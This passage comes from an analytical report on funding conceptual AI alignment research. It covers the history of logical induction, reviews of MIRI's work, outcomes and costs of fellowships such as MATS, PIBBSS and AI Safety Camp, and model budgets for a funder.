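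- The market keeps pricing "the *n*th digit of π is a 7" at 15 cents for one large *n* after another. A trader sells a share each time and pays out $1 about one time in ten, which makes an average profit of 5 cents. The price has to settle near 10 cents.

The paper gives an algorithm that meets the criterion and shows that many desirable properties follow from the criterion. For example, the market learns accurate prices for statements about its own prices and avoids the usual paradoxes. The 2012 result had achieved this only for a function that nobody could compute. The new algorithm is far too slow to use, and Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

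Scott Garrabrant's own *History of the Development of Logical Induction* gives the dates.

| Date | What happened | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| June 2013 | Garrabrant begins to think about how to combine different probabilities for the same fact | on his own |
| December 2013 | He describes his proposal to Demski, who turns out to be working on the same problem | a local meet-up |
| April 2014 | They start a study group, and later find that the proposal is bad | local group |
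| August 2014 | They visit MIRI; soon afterwards Garrabrant sets the group a test problem | short visit |
| March 2015 | After months of failures, he passes the test with an ugly algorithm | local group |
| May 2015 | He attends his first MIRI workshop | three days |
| July 2015 | He defines an intermediate goal | MIRI's summer fellows programme |
| December 2015 | He joins MIRI full time | job |
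| February 2016 | He sees that one betting rule covers both of his goals, and proves the core result with Jessica Taylor the same day | job |
| September 2016 | The paper appears, after six months of tidying | job |

The core result came two years and eight months after the first entry. The test problem was based on the first digits of enormous numbers. About 30% of these digits should be 1, and a good method should learn this without calculating them. This problem is close to the weakness in Demski's method that Hahn described in December 2013, although Garrabrant's account doesn't mention Hahn's report.

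The workshop played a small part. Its topic was decision theory, and Garrabrant says it gave him a habit of writing blog posts, because the organisers had reserved time for that. He owed more to meeting Demski by chance, to a group that kept returning to one problem, and finally to a job alongside people who could use his ideas within hours. The 2012 result took longer than its one week in November suggests, because the week began with an idea that Christiano had already worked out in part.

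### What outside reviewers thought

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, tried to judge MIRI's research before deciding how much money to give it. MIRI sent five results that it considered noteworthy from the previous 18 months. The selection left out older work partly because Christiano, by then one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, might have been involved in it. The review therefore covered the research programme that grew out of the early workshops, but not the definition of truth.

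Four technical advisers and eight outside academics read MIRI's papers for Open Philanthropy, and a programme officer, Daniel Dewey, spent about 100 hours on MIRI's wider research plans. The reviewers mostly found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The advisers' discussion suggested that the papers together amounted to about what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. Open Philanthropy decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year and gave $500,000.

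Reviewers made an exception for a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar that built a form of reasoning about one's own proofs into an existing proof-checking program. Both had attended MIRI's Oxford workshop in November 2013. The participant list doesn't show whether they met there, but a workshop could plausibly have started this kind of partnership.

MIRI had predicted that reviewers would not be impressed without long conversations. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, Soares (2016) agreed that two of the papers, both by Garrabrant and others, were not compelling on their own. One gave a method that respects logical relations between claims, and the other a method that learns statistical patterns. The interesting part was that the simple ways of doing each did not fit together, and the attempt to combine them led to logical induction.

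Only Dewey and Christiano assessed the fifth result, logical induction, because MIRI had not written it up and had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. A year later a leading machine learning researcher reviewed it very favourably. Largely because of that review, Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, although on balance its advisers remained sceptical (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017*, 2017). An evaluator relying only on the 2016 reviews would have judged the programme just before its best result came out.

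The advisers also generally doubted that solving MIRI's problems was crucial to making AI safer, and agreed that it was especially unlikely to help if powerful AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the method of training large neural networks. Soares answered that practical systems will use rules of thumb, but that a rule of thumb probably won't work well if it approximates a method that fails. This is a reasonable argument for studying the problem, but it doesn't show that the answer will come soon enough to help. Developers have since built the strongest AI systems with deep learning, not with anything like logical induction.

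The ideas in the two results have had modest influence. Catrin Campbell-Moore, a philosopher who attended the Oxford workshop, cited the March 2013 draft and developed a different approach in *How to express self-referential probability*. *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* grew out of a local group in Seattle. Demski and others have extended the betting criterion to agents that choose between actions, but he was involved from early on, so this is weaker evidence of influence than use by outsiders would be.

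MIRI has since shifted mainly to policy and public communication, and its agent foundations researchers left in 2024. Others still organise meetings on the subject. ILIAD, a conference on the mathematics of alignment, brought more than a hundred people to Berkeley in the late summer of 2024 and met again in 2025. At that size it resembles the Gordon conferences more than the 2012 workshop, so its organisers should probably expect it to produce new partnerships among participants rather than finished definitions.

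### Conceptual work in a three-month fellowship

Fellowships last longer than workshops, but newcomers may spend the whole time learning the subject. PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) tries to avoid this by choosing people who can already do research. Its fellows are mostly late-stage doctoral students and postdocs from fields such as neuroscience, philosophy and law, and it pairs most of them with alignment researchers for three months.

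*Retrospective*, by the organisers Nora and Dusan, covers the 2023 programme, which had 18 fellows and 11 mentors. Fellows worked remotely for the first half, then spent six weeks together in Prague. In Prague, one fellow wrote most of a paper that runs to more than 70 pages, and another counted about ten actual or possible new collaborators. Running the programme took the equivalent of one and a half full-time staff.

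The 2024 PIBBSS fellows spent all three months in a shared London office. PIBBSS reports that six of eight mentors rated the outcome 7 out of 10 or better. Fellows' projects became more polished and dealt more with current AI systems. The organisers had cut the closing retreat to save money and later regretted it.

Some of the projects were conceptual in this report's sense. In 2023 Martín Soto looked for a decision-making algorithm with a list of desired properties, found one that had many of them, and worked out which properties conflict. In 2024 Magdalena Wache wrote a full paper that formalises how causes at one level of description relate to causes at another. These examples are encouraging, but PIBBSS chose them for its own reports, and it is too early to know who will use the work.

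Dovetail, a much smaller fellowship, worked only on agent foundations. Its organiser writes in *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* that he received 14 applications and took on three people, plus one from a project he had led at AI Safety Camp, a part-time programme for newcomers. After three months the fellows had published four explanations of existing ideas, two posts with small original results and two opinion pieces, but no papers. He concluded that it takes about three months just to bring people up to speed, and extended the fellowship by four months.

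Each fellow worked about 240 hours, or six weeks full-time, since he paid the four of them about $24,000 in total at $25 an hour. A full-time fellowship might get further in three months, and so might one whose fellows already know the mathematics they need. He also let all four choose different projects, so they had less to discuss with each other and he had to follow four subjects. He thinks some would have been just as happy on a shared project, and wishes he had asked them to present their work to each other after a few weeks.

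### Planning the meeting

**Meetings can start from requirements that seem to conflict.** It is often unclear what would count as a solution to a conceptual problem. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a common approach of listing the properties a good answer should have and looking for conflicts between them. Organisers can do this on the first morning and ask for a small test case for each property, like the ten statements of which nine are true. Participants can then find out by lunchtime that a proposed definition fails, which is much more useful than discussing in general whether it sounds right.

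**Meetings should be small and include someone with a half-formed idea.** At Oberwolfach's cost of about €1,600 per guest per week, a week for four people costs about €6,400. A funder could pay for twelve such weeks for the price of one week-long workshop for fifty people. Most would probably lead nowhere, but the organisers would soon know which groups wanted to meet again.

**Organisers should leave a few days free at the end.** The 2012 group needed an extra day, and people with flights on Friday evening can't stay for one. The free days are also good for writing reports. Each report should name the people who had the idea, list the parts nobody has checked, and name one person who will check them within a month.

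**Funding should cover the time between meetings.** It could include a part-time salary for one person, and room hire and travel for a local group like Garrabrant and Demski's. If someone makes steady progress for a year, a job or a long visit is probably a better use of money than another workshop.

Organisers should ask for outside reviews late, and give the reviewers the write-up, the earlier failed attempts and some time with the researchers. They should also look for at least one reviewer who works on something else and might use the idea, because praise from people who already share the group's interests is weak evidence that a definition will last.

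## Judging fellowships that train alignment researchers

MATS is the largest alignment fellowship, so most of the evidence on turning newcomers into alignment researchers comes from it. It began in late 2021 and offered 126 places for the summer of 2026, far more than PIBBSS or Dovetail. Its name first stood for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars and now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security.

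### How MATS works

MATS moved to three intakes a year in 2026. The autumn intake ran for ten weeks, from 28 September to 4 December, and the winter one will run for twelve. Fellows work full-time, mostly in shared offices in Berkeley or London, and the programme covers their housing, meals and travel. For winter 2027, MATS offers a stipend of $6,400 a month and computer time for running and training AI models, worth up to $16,000 a month for technical projects and up to $8,000 for others.

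Applicants first choose broad tracks, such as theory or policy. Those who pass the early tests apply to streams, which are research agendas led by one or more mentors. MATS makes offers by combining the mentors' rankings of applicants with the applicants' rankings of streams.

According to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, fellows should expect at least an hour a week with their mentor. Most also have a weekly meeting with a research manager, a staff member who helps them plan the project and get past obstacles. Fellows hand in a research plan about halfway through and present their work at a symposium at the end.

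Fellows can then apply for an extension of six to twelve months, and about three quarters of them stay on. MATS (2026) estimates that the extension accounts for roughly 60% of the time fellows spend in the programme, so MATS is closer to a nine-month fellowship than a three-month one. At the rates for the autumn 2026 intake, the extension costs up to $15,680 a month per fellow in stipend and compute. A fellow who uses the full allowance for the first twelve weeks and a twelve-month extension costs more than $230,000, excluding housing and staff.

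Fellowships also take up mentors' time, which doesn't appear in the budget. In winter 2023–24, 95% of the mentors who answered a survey said that taking on another fellow would slow their own research.

### What the official totals count

MATS updates its totals with each call for applications.

| Date | Fellows so far | Publications | Citations | Share working in the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
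| December 2025 | 446 | 150+ | 7,400+ | about 80% |
| Spring 2026 | 527 | 200+ | 12,300+ | 80% of those who finished before 2025 |
| November 2026 | not given | 215+ | 17,000+ | 75% of those who finished before 2026 |

The first row gives MATS's own figures, which it published in its call for summer 2026 without explaining how it classified people's jobs. The rapid rise in citations mostly reflects older papers being cited more, since the number of publications grew much more slowly.

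The fall from 80% to 75% probably reflects the inclusion of the 2025 fellows, who made up about 178 of the 446 alumni at the end of that year. If 80% of the earlier alumni were still in the field, an overall figure of 75% implies that only about two thirds of the 2025 fellows were. Some of them may still have been looking for work after their extensions, so the lower figure doesn't show that the programme got worse.

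### The people who didn't answer

In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four intakes, from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Of the 72 who replied (a 46% response rate), 78% were working on alignment. About 85 alumni didn't answer, and people who have left a field are less likely to fill in a survey about it.

Let *r* be the response rate and *s* the share of respondents in the field. If everyone who didn't answer had left the field, the share of all alumni in it would be *r* × *s*, or 0.46 × 0.78 = 36%. If they had all stayed, it would be *r* × *s* + (1 − *r*), or 36% + 54% = 90%.

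| Assumption about people who didn't answer | Share of all alumni in the field |
|---|---|
| All had left | 36% |
| Half as likely to be in the field as those who answered | 57% |
| Just as likely | 78% |
| All had stayed | 90% |

The true value is probably between the second and third rows, though that is a guess. An evaluator could narrow the range with little effort by looking up 30 of the missing alumni, chosen at random.

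The 78% also combines two groups. About 49% of respondents were working or interning on alignment, and 29% were doing independent research, which can mean anything from a well-funded project to living on savings between applications. If only the first group is counted, the range for all alumni is 23% to 77%.

A newer survey, from the third quarter of 2025, has 123 respondents. Its results appear in *Where do MATS alumni go?*, part of *MATS fellow selection* (2026), a website of analyses based on the programme's internal records. The website lists no author or publisher. According to the website, the results are an upper bound because alumni who were doing well were more likely to reply.

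Some of the results can't be right. In the table of outcomes, about 95% of respondents are at an AI safety organisation and about 81% are at a frontier lab, one of the companies building the most capable AI systems. The two categories may overlap, but the 81% includes all 18 respondents from the extension that began in the late summer of 2025, and they can't all have had jobs at frontier labs within weeks of starting it.

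Alumni's answers about what they gained are more believable. They mentioned research or technical skill 32 times, a stronger CV 30 times, professional connections 24 times and a mentor's reference 21 times. So they think the programme helped them partly by teaching them and partly by vouching for them. Vouching helps the fellow, but if there are few jobs, it may only change which applicant gets one.

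### What fellows would have done instead

The scholars of winter 2023–24 gave some evidence on the counterfactual when MATS asked how they would have spent that winter without it. The most common answers were:

- independent alignment research without a mentor (24%)
- a job at a technology company outside alignment (21%)
- independent alignment research with a mentor (13%)
- taking classes (13%)

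At least 37% would therefore have been doing alignment research anyway. If all of them had stayed in the field and nobody else had joined it, a final share of 80% would mean that MATS added 43 percentage points. But some of the others would presumably have joined a year or two later, and some of the 37% would have left. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, thinks programmes like his should be compared with junior researchers who get a grant, move to a research hub and hope to find a mentor there. That group would probably do worse than people with a mentor, but nobody has tracked such a group.

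In the 2024 survey, 78% of those who answered the question about publications said theirs "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. This figure is hard to interpret because it combines the two answers, and "possibly" is compatible with a small effect. Fewer people reported a definite gain, with 10% saying that MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, 14% by one to six months, and 8% saying that MATS had made it much higher in quality. The most common type of publication was a post on the forum LessWrong, which 45% of respondents had written.

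MATS also asked about harm, which few programmes do. One person said they would have become a better engineer by staying in their old job. Another had strained their relationship with their doctoral supervisor by taking time away, and a third left feeling that they didn't belong in the field.

The best anecdotes are about the founding of new organisations. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, says Apollo almost certainly would not exist without MATS. MATS found it plausible, in a reply to a reader of its summer 2023 review, that the top one to five scholars account for most of a cohort's impact. If so, the percentage of scholars who stay in the field matters less than whether those few needed the programme. To find out, an evaluator should interview them, their early colleagues and their first funders.

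### The waiting list as a comparison group

MATS could answer much of this with records it already has. The same website's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the numbers for summer 2026.

| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 |
| Reached review by mentors | 804 |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 |
| Offered a place | 126 |
| Put on the waiting list | 63 |

Mentors wanted the 63 people on the waiting list, but wanted others more. The people on the list are similar to those who got in, especially since applications predict performance poorly. In three earlier intakes, applications explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings. Scores on a standard coding test predicted who got in but not how mentors rated them. The failure to predict ratings is less surprising than the website suggests, because most fellows had done well on the test, and a narrow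 range of scores can't predict much.

With 126 people in one group and 63 in the other, a single intake could reliably detect a gap of about 22 percentage points in the share working in the field two years later, such as 72% against 50%. Three such intakes, roughly a year's worth, could detect a gap of about 12 points. The comparison would still slightly favour the programme, because the mentors ranked the people on the waiting list lower. Drawing lots for the last 20 or 30 places would remove that bias.

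Some people on the waiting list will join another fellowship instead, which would make MATS look less useful than it is. This is common enough to matter, since 21.5% of people in a dataset of 647 current and former fellows of nine programmes, including MATS and PIBBSS, had done at least one other fellowship. About 12% had done one before, 11% did one afterwards, and a few did both. For MATS the figures were 15% before and 7% after, which fits its reputation as a late step. For ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge, they were 10% before and 20% after.

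Each of these programmes can count the same person as a success, so funders can't add their alumni totals together. The dataset's compiler estimated how many alumni stayed in AI safety and got a share similar to MATS's own. If programmes of different lengths and styles keep about the same share of people in the field, much of the result probably comes from whom they select. But the compiler judged people's jobs by eye and intended only a rough estimate. About 4.5% of the fellows were at frontier companies outside the safety teams, where they may be making AI more capable rather than safer.

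### What the extension adds

The extension could matter more than the first three months. Staff who reviewed the April–July 2024 extension told MATS that scholars had only begun to build momentum in the ten-week programme and were "far from having strong results for publication". Around 75% of the scholars then published a paper, a blog post or code. Three of the 18 who answered a follow-up about five months after the extension ended had no job or other paid position.

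*Do application features predict post-program publications?* counts how many fellows in each intake had at least one publication by the spring of 2026.

| Intake | Main programme only | Main programme and extension |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 14 of 26 | 19 of 25 |
| Summer 2024 | 26 of 42 | 31 of 33 |
| Winter 2025 | 19 of 27 | 37 of 46 |
| Summer 2025 | 10 of 21 | 47 of 75 |
| Total | 59% | 75% |

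People who did the extension published more in every intake. But MATS chooses them partly on their mentor's endorsement and on reviews of their work so far, so they were already more likely to publish. The 16-point gap is therefore probably larger than the extension's effect. The extension may also improve the papers more than it increases their number, which the table can't show.

### What fellows work on

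In winter 2023–24, 52% of the final MATS presentations were on interpretability, which studies the numbers inside a trained AI system to learn how it arrives at its answers. MATS later decided that this was too much. For winter 2025 it set up an independent advisory board to help choose mentors, and reduced the share of interpretability in favour of evaluations, oversight and control. Counting the posters in the symposium lists of MATS (2025) and MATS (2026) gives the newer mix.

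| Subject | Summer 2025 (71 posters) | Winter 2026 (54 posters) |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 15% | 31% |
| Oversight and control: supervising AI systems that may not be trustworthy | 30% | 24% |
| Evaluations: tests of what a system can do and tends to do | 20% | 11% |
| Governance and strategy | 11% | 15% |
| Agency: what it means for a system to have goals and act on them | 13% | 11% |
| Security | 11% | 7% |

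Most of the conceptual work is in the agency group, which also does experiments. In summer 2025, four of its nine posters reported experiments on language models, including one on how well models can negotiate with weaker ones. The other five, judging by their abstracts, proposed a formal framework or definition, such as a theory of how smaller agents combine into larger ones. Those five were about 7% of all the posters, though some from other groups may also be conceptual.

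In a good example from the winter 2026 posters, a team studied an agent that makes decisions at different times and has to predict what its later self will do. They showed that the agent can get stuck in a pattern where each version distrusts the next and acts accordingly, which gives the next version a reason to distrust the one after it. The pattern is stable even though it makes every version worse off. MIRI's workshops began with a similar problem, so a three-month fellowship can evidently produce at least a first version of a result on this kind of problem.

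### Does a short fellowship discourage conceptual work?

Critics argue that the timetable steers newcomers towards experiments. A fellow who spends two weeks choosing a project has about a month to show progress before the research plan is due. Fellows can still present a poster about an experiment that finds nothing, but usually not about a definition that fails in week six. Logical induction took Garrabrant more than two and a half years, and Dovetail's fellows needed three months just to catch up.

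Fellows also need publications to get jobs. At the end of the winter 2023–24 programme, over 60% of scholars named their publication record as an obstacle to a career in the field. Suppose, for illustration, that an experiment has a 70% chance of giving a fellow something to publish within the year and a new definition has a 10% chance. If employers value the two papers equally, the experiment is the better choice for the fellow's career, even if a successful definition would be worth ten times as much to the field.

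The extension only partly solves this problem. MATS decides who gets one based largely on the first ten or twelve weeks, so a fellow who wants a year for a hard conceptual problem first has to make it look promising in three months. Some tracks also call for finished work by then. MATS's *Strategy and Forecasting* tells applicants that mentors will plan projects to produce something concrete, such as a report or policy memo, by the end of the programme.

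But length can't be the whole explanation. The share of interpretability fell from 52% to 15% and then rose to 31%, while the main programme stayed at ten to twelve weeks. Mentors largely decide what fellows work on, and MATS decides which mentors to take. For winter 2027, MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists six theory streams and more than 30 empirical ones, and four of the six also appear on the empirical list. The two listed only as theory are those of the researcher Richard Ngo and the Alignment Research Center, which looks for mathematical explanations of how neural networks behave.

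Selection has the same effect. *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* found that, among empirical streams in summer 2026, a high mathematics score greatly raised an applicant's chances with interpretability mentors but made little difference with evaluations or control mentors. Mathematicians who might have worked on definitions are therefore especially attractive to interpretability streams, which have more places for them.

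Defenders of the present mix think it is right. They say most senior researchers already have more good ideas than they can carry out, so the field is short of people who can run difficult experiments on large models. Someone who has never trained a model may also have poor judgement about which theories matter. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and the resulting recommendations included giving trainees access to the kind of code that companies use in their products.

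*the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, a post by a MATS staff member, agrees that MATS mainly places "Iterators", who are good at improving an existing line of research through experiments. The post contrasts them with "Connectors", who turn a theoretical idea into a new research agenda. The share of strong Connectors seems to have fallen, although their number has probably risen as the programme has grown.

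Critics answer that there may be plenty of ideas for the next experiment but very few that look likely to solve alignment. They also point out that AI systems now do much of the programming, which makes judgement about what to build more valuable. Part of the disagreement is about the field's main shortage, and a fellowship's results can't settle that. But the defenders' argument about mentors is strong whatever the shortage is. In the 2024 survey, 72% of alumni said mentorship was the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value, and the mentors who helped least were mostly short of time or experience. If a fellowship added ten places for conceptual work without good mentors, those fellows would probably drift back to experiments.

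A funder who wants more conceptual work could therefore start by paying two or three experienced theorists to mentor, and promise their fellows a full year from the start. The mentor could review progress after three months, and ask for a list of failed definitions and why they failed instead of a poster. A programme could fairly easily test whether this changes what people choose to study by offering the year to half of the fellows in its theory track and comparing their topics with those of the other half. The test would take several intakes, since MATS made only 36 offers for summer 2026 to people who had ticked the theory track, and many of them had ticked other tracks too.

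### AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp, which started in 2018, is the best-known part-time alternative. Teams of about three to six people work on a project for a few months, mostly online and alongside a job or degree. The camp has no competitive stipend or large compute budget, so it can admit people at a much earlier stage than MATS does.

In 2021 one of its teams studied programs that had learned to play simple video games. One program was trained to collect a coin that was always at the end of the level, but it learned to run to the end instead. When the researchers moved the coin, the program played just as skilfully but ran past it. The team later called this problem "goal misgeneralisation", now a standard term in alignment research, which makes this a rare conceptual result from a programme for newcomers. They presented the paper at a major conference in 2022. A project from the first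 camp, on agents in situations that depend on predictions of their own behaviour, did not reach a major conference until 2021.

The organisers are unusually frank about how much difference the camp made. Their list of outputs includes a long series of posts on what it means for a system to have a goal, but one organiser notes there that the lead writer was already working on the subject and would probably have written as much without the camp.

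The organisers also commissioned an assessment from Arb Research, an outside consultancy, which reported in January 2024. Arb surveyed participants and tracked their later careers. It estimated that 5–10% of them had plausibly become AI safety researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field, at a cost of $12,000 to $30,000 per additional researcher. This implies that the camp spent only about $1,200 to $1,500 per participant.

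MATS's stipend and compute for a fellow on a non-technical project come to about $43,000 over twelve weeks. If MATS were the deciding factor for 40% of its fellows, it would spend at least $108,000 per extra researcher, or at least $216,000 if the share were 20%. The comparison is unfair to MATS, whose fellows get much more training and may be much better researchers at the end. Arb also based its figure on participants' own accounts of what they would have done otherwise, and didn't measure how good the new researchers were.

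The two programmes also depend on each other. Nine people in the dataset of fellows had done both the camp and MATS, and it's hard to say which should get the credit for them. A cheap part-time project may be a good way for a funder to find out who would benefit from an expensive fellowship, much as a workshop can show which groups deserve a longer stay.

### Fellowships at AI companies

AI companies also supervise newcomers. Since 2025, Anthropic has run its own fellows programme, in which people from outside the company work full-time with its researchers on safety projects for several months. It also has a stream within MATS, where its staff pitch projects at the start, fellows spend about a week trying some out, and they begin work on an assigned project in the second week. Fellows can also pitch their own ideas. MATS says that fellows in this stream often get further funding and mentorship,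 usually finish with a paper as first or joint first author, and often take jobs at Anthropic, OpenAI or Redwood Research, a non-profit.

Company fellowships can offer a quick route to a job and mentors who know the latest models. Fellows also save time by starting from a list of already thought-out projects, a practice other fellowships could copy. But a pitched project with a one-week trial suits experiments far better than a problem nobody has yet stated clearly, so these fellowships are likely to be a poor source of new definitions.

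Hiring is also a misleading measure of success for company-run fellowships. A company that hires half its fellows may have trained them well, or may have used the fellowship as a long job interview for people it would have hired anyway. The fellows' work may still be valuable, but an outside funder has little reason to subsidise it. It makes more sense for the funder to pay for people and problems that companies are unlikely to choose.

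## Dividing a budget for alignment research capacity

Suppose a funder has $5 million to commit over two years and wants more conceptual alignment research. It makes sense to first find out what the field lacks, then choose formats that supply it, hold back money for follow-up, and set the date of the first review before making any grants. The formats cost similar amounts per person per week, so price matters less than one might expect.

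### What a week costs

Mathematisches Forschungsinstitut Oberwolfach's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) shows running costs of about €3.7 million, excluding investments and money carried over to the next year. About 2,350 people came in person, so each guest cost nearly €1,600, about the same as in 2022. The institute reimburses some early-career guests for up to €1,000 of travel, which is a reasonable guess at the average guest's travel costs.

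Schloss Dagstuhl's *Expenses* lists a fee of €300 for a five-day seminar with room and meals, plus €10 a day from 2026. German governments cover most of the real cost. In 2024 Schloss Dagstuhl put their contribution at about €3.2 million a year, which is roughly €1,000 for each of its 3,232 guests in 2025. Adding the fee gives about €1,300 per guest, but the true cost is probably lower because the government money also pays for a bibliography database and a publishing service.

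A rough price for a year-long residency is Oberwolfach's weekly hosting cost plus a German postdoc's salary, about €1,540 a week. Kidd put the cost of each additional MATS fellow at $40,800 when the programme was raising money for 2026, or $3,400 a week over twelve weeks. A new programme would cost more per fellow, because MATS already has offices and staff.

The table takes a euro as $1.15.

| Format | Hosting or programme | Travel or salary | Total per person-week |
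|---|---|---|---|
| Oberwolfach workshop | $1,840 | $1,150 travel | $3,000 |
| Dagstuhl Seminar, full cost | $1,500 | $1,150 travel | $2,650 |
| Dagstuhl Seminar, fee only | $400 | $1,150 travel | $1,550 |
| Year-long residency | $1,840 | $1,770 salary | $3,600 |
| MATS fellowship | $3,400 | included | $3,400 |

At full cost, the most expensive format costs only about a third more than the cheapest. If the funder also had to pay the workshop guests' salaries, an Oberwolfach week would cost about $4,800 per person, more than any other format.

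Funders can save more by using places that somebody else already pays for. At the Isaac Newton Institute, a British public grant pays for the staff and for long-term visitors' housing. The institute's *Annual Report 2023-2024* estimates that this grant attracts a roughly equal amount from other sources, much of it for fellowships that bring key people for long stays. A funder who pays for such a fellowship gets the use of the building and the company of the other visitors at almost no extra cost, but the institute chooses the subjects.

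### Finding the shortage

Conceptual work can be held up by a lack of problems, newcomers, mentors, or experienced people with free time. In a few weeks of phone calls, a funder can learn a lot about which of these is in short supply.

| Shortage | How to tell | What to pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Well-posed problems | Ask ten theorists for a problem that a newcomer could start on tomorrow. Few can name one. | workshops and small-team weeks |
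| Newcomers | Theorists have problems and time, but no suitable applicants. | summer schools and fellowships |
| Mentors | Theorists turn away good applicants because they have no time to supervise them. | release from other duties, in return for mentoring |
| Experienced people with free time | Theorists have problems they want to work on, and teach or manage instead. | residencies, or release from teaching at home |

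MATS describes reducing the risks from AI as one of the world's most "talent-constrained" challenges. That view is unsurprising from an organization that trains people. But more than 2,200 people applied for its 126 places in summer 2026, and its mentors wanted 63 more people than they got. The field as a whole evidently has no shortage of people who want to start.

Conceptual work probably has a shortage of mentors, since MATS lists only six theory streams for winter 2027. MATS may see a need to support senior researchers as well as newcomers. Kidd's plans for 2026 and beyond included a residency of one to two years for them, along with a third yearly intake and larger cohorts.

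### When mentors run out before money

A funder can always pay for more stipends, but the number of people able to judge a new definition grows slowly, so mentors' hours need their own budget.

The figures here are guesses. Suppose a newcomer to conceptual work needs five hours of a mentor's time a week for the first twelve weeks, including the mentor's reading, and two hours a week afterwards. A three-month fellow then uses 60 hours and a year-long fellow uses 140. Suppose six theorists can each spare four hours a week for 40 weeks a year. Together they can provide 1,920 hours of mentoring over two years.

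| | Three-month fellowship | Year-long fellowship |
|---|---|---|
| Cost at $3,400 a week | $41,000 | $177,000 |
| Mentor hours | 60 | 140 |
| Fellows that 1,920 hours can support | 32 | 13 |
| Money spent by then | $1.3 million | $2.3 million |

So the mentors run out of time once the funder has spent between a quarter and a half of the $5 million, and any further money would fund fellows whom nobody has time to supervise. If newcomers needed only two hours of supervision a week from the start, the same mentors could take 80 three-month fellows at a cost of $3.3 million, about two thirds of the budget. It is worth asking mentors to log their hours for one intake, because the estimate of hours per newcomer largely determines how soon their time runs out.

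The six theorists may also have less time than it appears, since they already mentor for MATS. A second fellowship that recruits them as mentors adds places for fellows without increasing the total supervision available.

Research managers and shared mentoring can both stretch mentors' time. According to MATS's *Summer 2025*, research managers meet weekly with most mentors and most fellows. They can take over much of the planning, but probably not finding out why a definition fails. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, most fellows in the Alignment Research Center's stream work on several projects and some have more than one mentor, so a fellow can keep working when one mentor is busy.

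The most direct way to add mentoring is to pay for a theorist's time. If $150,000 pays for half of a theorist's working year, that is about 920 hours. If the theorist mentors for half of those hours, the resulting 460 hours are enough for seven three-month fellows or three year-long ones. The other 460 hours go to the theorist's own research, which may be as valuable as the mentoring.

### Follow-up money and the first review

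A fifth of the budget, $1 million, is a reasonable amount to hold back until the funder knows which projects deserve more. It would pay for seven three-month fellows to stay for the rest of a year, or for 22 teams of five to meet for three separate weeks.

Some ways of following up a workshop are cheap. Dagstuhl hosts research meetings of up to 25 people for up to five days, and according to Schloss Dagstuhl's *Research Meetings*, organisers need only make an informal request. At the 2026 fee of €470 for five days, a team of five could meet for about $8,500 including travel, compared with $15,000 at Oberwolfach's full cost. Oberwolfach's Simons Visiting Professors, who come from outside Europe, can extend a workshop trip with up to two weeks at a European university. They receive €135 a day, and the host university provides a room.

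The first review could take place 15 months after the first grant, when the early fellows have finished and teams have had time to meet again or break up. Before deciding how to spend the reserve, the reviewers should ask who is still working, which definitions have survived, and whether mentors gave the hours they promised. They should not judge the programme by its papers yet, because the CeMENT workshops showed almost no effect after one year and a clear one after five. It is better to judge newcomers after three years and ideas after five or more. A further $100,000 would pay somebody to keep the records and trace the people who narrowly missed a place.

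### Three ways to spend the rest

That leaves $3.9 million. The divisions below use the costs above and all assume that the six theorists give their 1,920 hours.

| What the funder buys | Many newcomers | Longer fellowships | Problems first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-month fellows, $41,000 | 73 | | |
| Year-long fellows, $177,000 | | 20 | 7 |
| Half-time release of a theorist for a year, $150,000 | 6 | 2 | |
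| Workshops for 28 people, $84,000 | | | 6 |
| Teams of five for three weeks, $45,000 | | | 22 |
| Year-long residencies, $190,000 | | | 6 |
| Total | $3.9 million | $3.8 million | $3.9 million |
| Mentor hours needed | 4,380 | 2,800 | 980 |

To compare them, the funder has to guess the chance that each fellow will be working on conceptual problems three years later and would not have been without the fellowship. For a three-month fellow, 10% seems a fair guess, the top of the 5–10% range that Arb Research estimated for AI Safety Camp. Nobody has measured the figure for a year-long fellowship, so the next table uses two values.

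| Assumptions | Many newcomers | Longer fellowships | Problems first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% for three months, 30% for a year | 7.3 | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| 10% for three months, 40% for a year | 7.3 | 8.0 | 2.8 |
| 10% and 30%, but theorists won't sell their time | 3.2 | 3.9 | 2.1 |

*Extra conceptual researchers after three years, not counting the reserve.*

The choice between year-long and three-month fellowships depends on guesses about how much the longer one raises the chance of success and whether the funder can buy mentors' time. If the funder can, a year-long fellowship has to be about 3.7 times as likely to succeed as a three-month one to be the better choice. If not, it has to be only about 2.5 times as likely, because a year-long fellow uses over four times as much money but little more than twice as many mentor hours. So if a year triples the chance of success, the better choice depends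 on whether a handful of theorists will agree to be released from their other work, which the funder can find out by asking them.

In that last case, the newcomers division would leave about $2.6 million unspent, which the funder could spend on workshops, small teams and residencies, all of which need little mentoring.

The problems-first division looks poor in this table because the table counts only people. If one team in ten produced a definition that outsiders took up (nobody knows the real rate), the 22 teams would produce about two, and the residents might add another. The fellowships also depend on having good problems to work on. If a lack of them cut a three-month fellow's chance of becoming a researcher from 10% to below 3%, the 73 newcomers would yield fewer researchers than the seven fellows in the problems-first division, who could start on problems from the workshops and teams.

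### More newcomers or longer support

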